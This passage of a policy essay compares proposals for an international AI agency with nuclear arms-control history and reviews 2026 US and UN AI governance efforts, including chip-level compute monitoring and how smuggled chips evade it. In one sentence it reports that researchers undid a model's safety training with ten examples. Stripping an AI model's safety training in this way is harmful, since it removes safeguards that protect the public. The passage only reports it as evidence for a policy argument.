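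The history supports them only in part. Stalin would probably have refused a fairer plan too, since other obstacles were nearly enough to prevent agreement on their own. The NPT also locked in the lead of five nuclear-armed countries, yet most of the world signed it. Most signatories had no prospect of catching up or did not want to. The narrower lesson is that a country is unlikely to accept permanent second place if it expects to catch up. China is in that position. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and China about 15%. Yet in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the leading American ones at a fraction of the cost.

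### What an IAEA for AI would inspect

Belfield (2024) makes one of the more detailed proposals in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. It covers only frontier AI, the largest and most capable general models. Inspectors would concentrate on training, in which a model learns from data, because it needs huge data centres full of specialised chips. Belfield expected that by 2030 a single training run could use tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. Many steps in the supply of AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, while each type of export-controlled nuclear equipment has 6 to 59.

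National rules would come first. A company planning a training run above a certain size would notify its government, describe its security and share the results of safety tests. Regulators might later have to approve each run in advance. The international agency would then grow in five phases:

1. Government institutes test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon.
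2. The institutes pool their data and agree on methods.
3. Governments turn these methods into common standards at international AI summits.
4. The agency checks compliance, at first by comparing companies' conduct with their published promises and later by monitoring chips remotely.
5. Inspectors visit data centres to see whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring features on the chips.

One idea for remote monitoring is to send a cryptographic puzzle to chips picked at random. A chip busy with an undeclared training run will not solve it in time. If a company secretly uses 10% of its chips for such a run, an auditor who tests 50 chips has a 99.5% chance of picking at least one of those chips (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). If the company uses only 1%, the chance falls to about 40%, and the auditor would have to test about 300 chips to raise it to 95%.

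The auditor would learn whether a chip was free but nothing about its work. This would ease the conflict between verification and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe, as the factory-gate sensor did for the 1987 missile treaty. In this respect, AI might be easier to inspect than Stalin's Soviet Union was.

But the method works only on chips the auditor knows about, much as inspectors in Iraq saw only what the government had declared. Belfield therefore wants a registry that gives every advanced chip its own identity. Some chips would still go unregistered. Gomes reports that one smuggling network moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, far too few for the training runs Belfield foresaw but enough for many smaller jobs.

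### Who would join, and why

Companies that operate in many countries might welcome one set of rules, and governments would want to know that other countries were following them too. The main incentive Belfield proposes is access to chips. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, only countries whose rules the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. The agency would also help its members use AI, as the IAEA does with nuclear technology.

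In *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), Wasil, Barnett and colleagues found the same kind of inducement in the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban. They also expect an AI agency to give the leading countries extra influence. On the IAEA's Board, 13 of the 35 seats now go to countries with advanced nuclear technology.

The chip agreement would be hard to reconcile with the warning from Boudreaux and colleagues. It would build on American export controls, and Belfield also proposes a partnership led by the United States to train the most advanced models. A rival could easily see this as another Baruch Plan. Controlling the supply of uranium failed once other countries found their own. Advanced chips are much harder to make than uranium is to find, so the inducement might last longer, but a country that learned to make them would have little reason to stay in the agreement.

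### Three objections

Critics of an AI agency modelled on the IAEA say that governments agreed on the nuclear danger in 1957 and do not agree about AI. Belfield replies that the major powers already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing will supply the missing evidence. The critics also overlook how much the IAEA's founders quarrelled over safeguards. But the early agency could work despite such disagreement because it had very little power, and its inspectors gained more power only slowly. An AI agency founded on the same terms might have as little to do at first.

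A second objection is that software is hard to count. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and the IAEA can ask a country to account for each kilogram of plutonium, but a model is a file. Belfield answers that the training is physical even if the result is not. This is convincing about training but not about what happens afterwards. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model has learned, so anyone can download and change them, and nobody can recall a model once it is published. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers then lose control, though export controls can still work at the right points. By 2025 one website hosted more than two million public models. Gomes describes an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

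The third objection is that the IAEA has failed. Belfield thinks most assessments are favourable, but Wasil and colleagues give a more mixed picture. An Iranian opposition group, not the agency, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Inspectors then confirmed violations, and sanctions and negotiations led to a deal in 2015. Iran was complying with the deal when the United States withdrew in 2018, and throughout these events the agency could only report what was happening.

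The treaty banning biological weapons has no formal system for checking compliance, which made it easier for the Soviet Union to run a large secret programme until defectors revealed it. The United States rejected one verification proposal partly to protect companies' secrets, and AI companies will probably raise the same concern. Weak inspection is still better than none, but an inspection agency is unlikely to stop a determined major power.

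### Did lawmakers wait too long on social media, or act too fast?

Commentators have drawn opposite lessons from social media. The Atlantic article reprinted by Majalla blames American regulators for failing to foresee how Facebook would behave, which implies that waiting to regulate is harmful. R Street, a think tank that favours limited government, warns instead about hasty lawmaking.

The American record includes problems with both acting early and waiting. The Supreme Court struck down James Exon's indecency rules. But the FTC hurt its chances of getting a general privacy law by not asking for one until 2000. Waiting also did considerable harm in the Instagram case, even though Meta later won in court.

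These examples concern different kinds of decision. Acting quickly did the most harm when lawmakers tried to define acceptable speech in a medium they barely knew, while waiting did the most harm when a step, such as a merger, was hard to reverse. A rule that makes AI developers report what they are building is fairly cheap and easy to repeal, so lawmakers have little reason to wait until they fully understand the technology. A detailed law about what a chatbot may say carries much more of the risk that worries R Street.

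### What is different about AI

Several differences affect how long a window might stay open.

| | Atomic energy after 1945 | Frontier AI | Effect on timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Governments | Mostly private companies | A national law can reach them without a treaty, but they can lobby against it |
| Early users | Very few | The general public and businesses | People come to depend on the technology before the rules exist |
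| Shock | Hiroshima | No single event | Attention is harder to concentrate |
| Verification | Mines and plants | Visible data centres, but models that anyone can copy | Some controls have to come before release |
| Speed | Four years from Hiroshima to the Soviet bomb | 10,000 times more computing power per training run in about four years, from GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Rules may be out of date before governments adopt them |

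Observers disagree about how widely AI development has spread. A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argued that it spans tens of firms and countries, so policymakers should work mainly on norms of responsible behaviour instead of trying to contain it. Belfield counts only five to ten companies that matter. The Bulletin's figure fits AI in general and Belfield's fits the most expensive models, so a rule that suits one group of developers may not suit the other.

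Rapid change is a serious problem for any rule based on computing power. Suppose that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three, which is below the 10²⁵ operations at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. The European Commission can change this threshold without going back to the full Parliament, but a treaty among rival powers would be much harder to update. Seven years passed between Eisenhower's speech and the IAEA's first general safeguards, and Belfield expected training runs to grow another 10,000-fold in the seven years from GPT-4 to 2030.

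AI has had no Hiroshima, but this is less clearly a disadvantage. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments not to wait for another warning shot before banning superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people. The atomic case gives a further reason not to count on one. Hiroshima made world leaders discuss international control, but it also made Stalin enlarge his bomb programme. An AI disaster might likewise persuade governments that they need the technology more.

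### How much can four cases prove?

Even if all four cases had ended the same way, they would prove little. If early proposals for strict rules failed 47% of the time, four chosen at random would all fail about one time in twenty. These four were neither chosen at random nor independent. The Baruch Plan and the IAEA involved the same technology and the same two superpowers, and the US government's preference for light regulation shaped both the internet and social media.

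People also remember these cases because of how they turned out. Imagine 100 new technologies, each with an early proposal for strict rules that the government rejects. Ten of them end in concentrated control, and historians write about those ten. Readers of these histories will see that the rules were needed every time, but an official deciding at the time faced only a one-in-ten chance that they would be. Adopting the rules could still have been right, but only if missing a harmful case did more than nine times as much harm as restricting a harmless one. Studying the other 90 would show how much harm the unnecessary rules would have done.

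Hatz reports a similar caution from the philosopher Toby Ord, who notes that we cannot directly observe what would have happened if events had gone differently. The cases are more useful for finding obstacles that a planner might overlook than for estimating the odds of success.

### The American framework of 2026

The four tests are easier to apply to current attempts, because nobody yet knows how they will end. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Three months later the Commerce Department cancelled a Biden-era rule on AI technology exports two days before it was due to take effect, according to NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank.

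The policy changed in June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, inviting developers to submit their most advanced models for government review before release. The White House had postponed a signing ceremony in May because of worries about American competitiveness, then cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, still opens with a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

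On the first test, the framework is workable because officials have a mandate and a procedure. Agencies use a classified assessment of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks to decide which ones the framework covers, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. But Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the government had still not published the framework in October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether developers could also share those models with foreign governments.

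The second test is whether anyone could block it. The president did not need Congress. Developers could in theory decline to take part, but in practice they have reason to be careful about refusing. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system. The sudden change left some people in the industry longing for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

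The framework does reasonably well on the third test, because officials already understand the danger of cyberattacks and can measure it. It is weakest on the fourth. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) thinks the framework has the basic structure of a good system but should have been mandatory. A later president could revoke the order as easily as this administration removed its predecessor's rules.

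Even if the framework lasts, it may not spread control. Heath (2026) objects in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that it relies on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Michael Froomkin made much the same complaint about the Commerce Department and ICANN in 2000. The companies have lost some of their power to decide alone, but much of that power has gone to a few officials working in secret. A statute with published criteria and a right of appeal would fix part of this problem and be harder to undo.

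### The UN's dialogue

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states took part, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), and the next session will be in New York in May 2027. A scientific panel of 40 independent experts presented a report prepared in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The panel warned that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's abilities (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all*, 2026).

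The dialogue fails the first test because it had no rule for governments to adopt. Nobody had much reason to block it, and the General Assembly had created it by consensus. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in human rights law, while the joint statement of the Group of 77 developing countries and China did not mention human rights. EJIL: Talk! found very little in the statements about where governments might deal with threats to peace and security. The discussion forum that came out of the UN's internet summit in 2005 started similarly and never gained power over the root.

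Governments did agree that they want wider access to AI, and according to EJIL: Talk!, this could lead to real commitments. This is a more promising beginning than it may look, because the IAEA's founders used an offer of technology to win support for inspection. A similar offer for AI would work only if the countries with the chips and models offered something valuable and attached conditions from the start. The United States undercut the IAEA by offering reactors directly, and AI companies could undercut such an offer in the same way because they already sell their services almost everywhere.

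### Calls to slow down

AI was a leading subject when heads of government met at the UN in September 2026. One candidate for secretary-general wanted it regulated like nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed leaders' calls to pace development but asked for practical measures. The institute campaigns against the race to superintelligence.

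*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", one of the more practical drafts. Chips would have built-in limits on large training runs, a registry would track the chips from factory to user, and governments would license buyers and restrict production. The proposal partly passes the first test, though its designers admit that some of the hardware is not ready. They also say they do not assume the political will exists.

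For now, it fails the second test. NIPP describes the United States as publicly committed to winning an AI race. China responded in July 2025 by proposing a world organisation for AI cooperation, but this was not an offer to stop. Companies could try to slow down together without a treaty, but an agreement among competitors to hold back their products may break American antitrust law, so they would probably need permission from the US government, which wants to win the race.

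### Is a window open now?

Al Ramiah and colleagues believe that a founding moment for AI governance is open now and may close within a few years. They cite a forecast that leading companies could reach dangerous thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028. Miotti also wants governments to act immediately. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the chemical weapons inspectorate, take encouragement from the world's record with nuclear weapons and infectious disease. Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that outsiders can verify and audit limits on how companies develop and release frontier AI.

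Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, considers an IAEA for AI unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control (Lenta.ru, *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026). *AI Governance* (2026), from the Technology Policy Institute, doubts that governance models from other dangerous technologies fit AI at all. It attributes the weak results to date more to a lack of basic analysis than to a lack of political will, and proposes a research institution like RAND, which shaped American nuclear strategy.

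In 1946, by contrast, the analysis of atomic energy was quick, and politics was the obstacle. But more time for research might have exposed the consultants' mistake about denatured fuel. Relying on chip monitoring could turn out to be a similar mistake for AI. Engineers can test the monitoring now, in data centres whose owners agree, without waiting for the US and Chinese governments to want a treaty.

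The optimists and the doubters are partly talking about different opportunities. Congress could probably make the US review of new models mandatory and public through ordinary legislation, and the 1946 law on civilian control of atomic energy shows that such a settlement can last. An inspectorate with access to both American and Chinese data centres would require both governments to change their minds, and nothing either has done in 2026 suggests that they are close to doing so.
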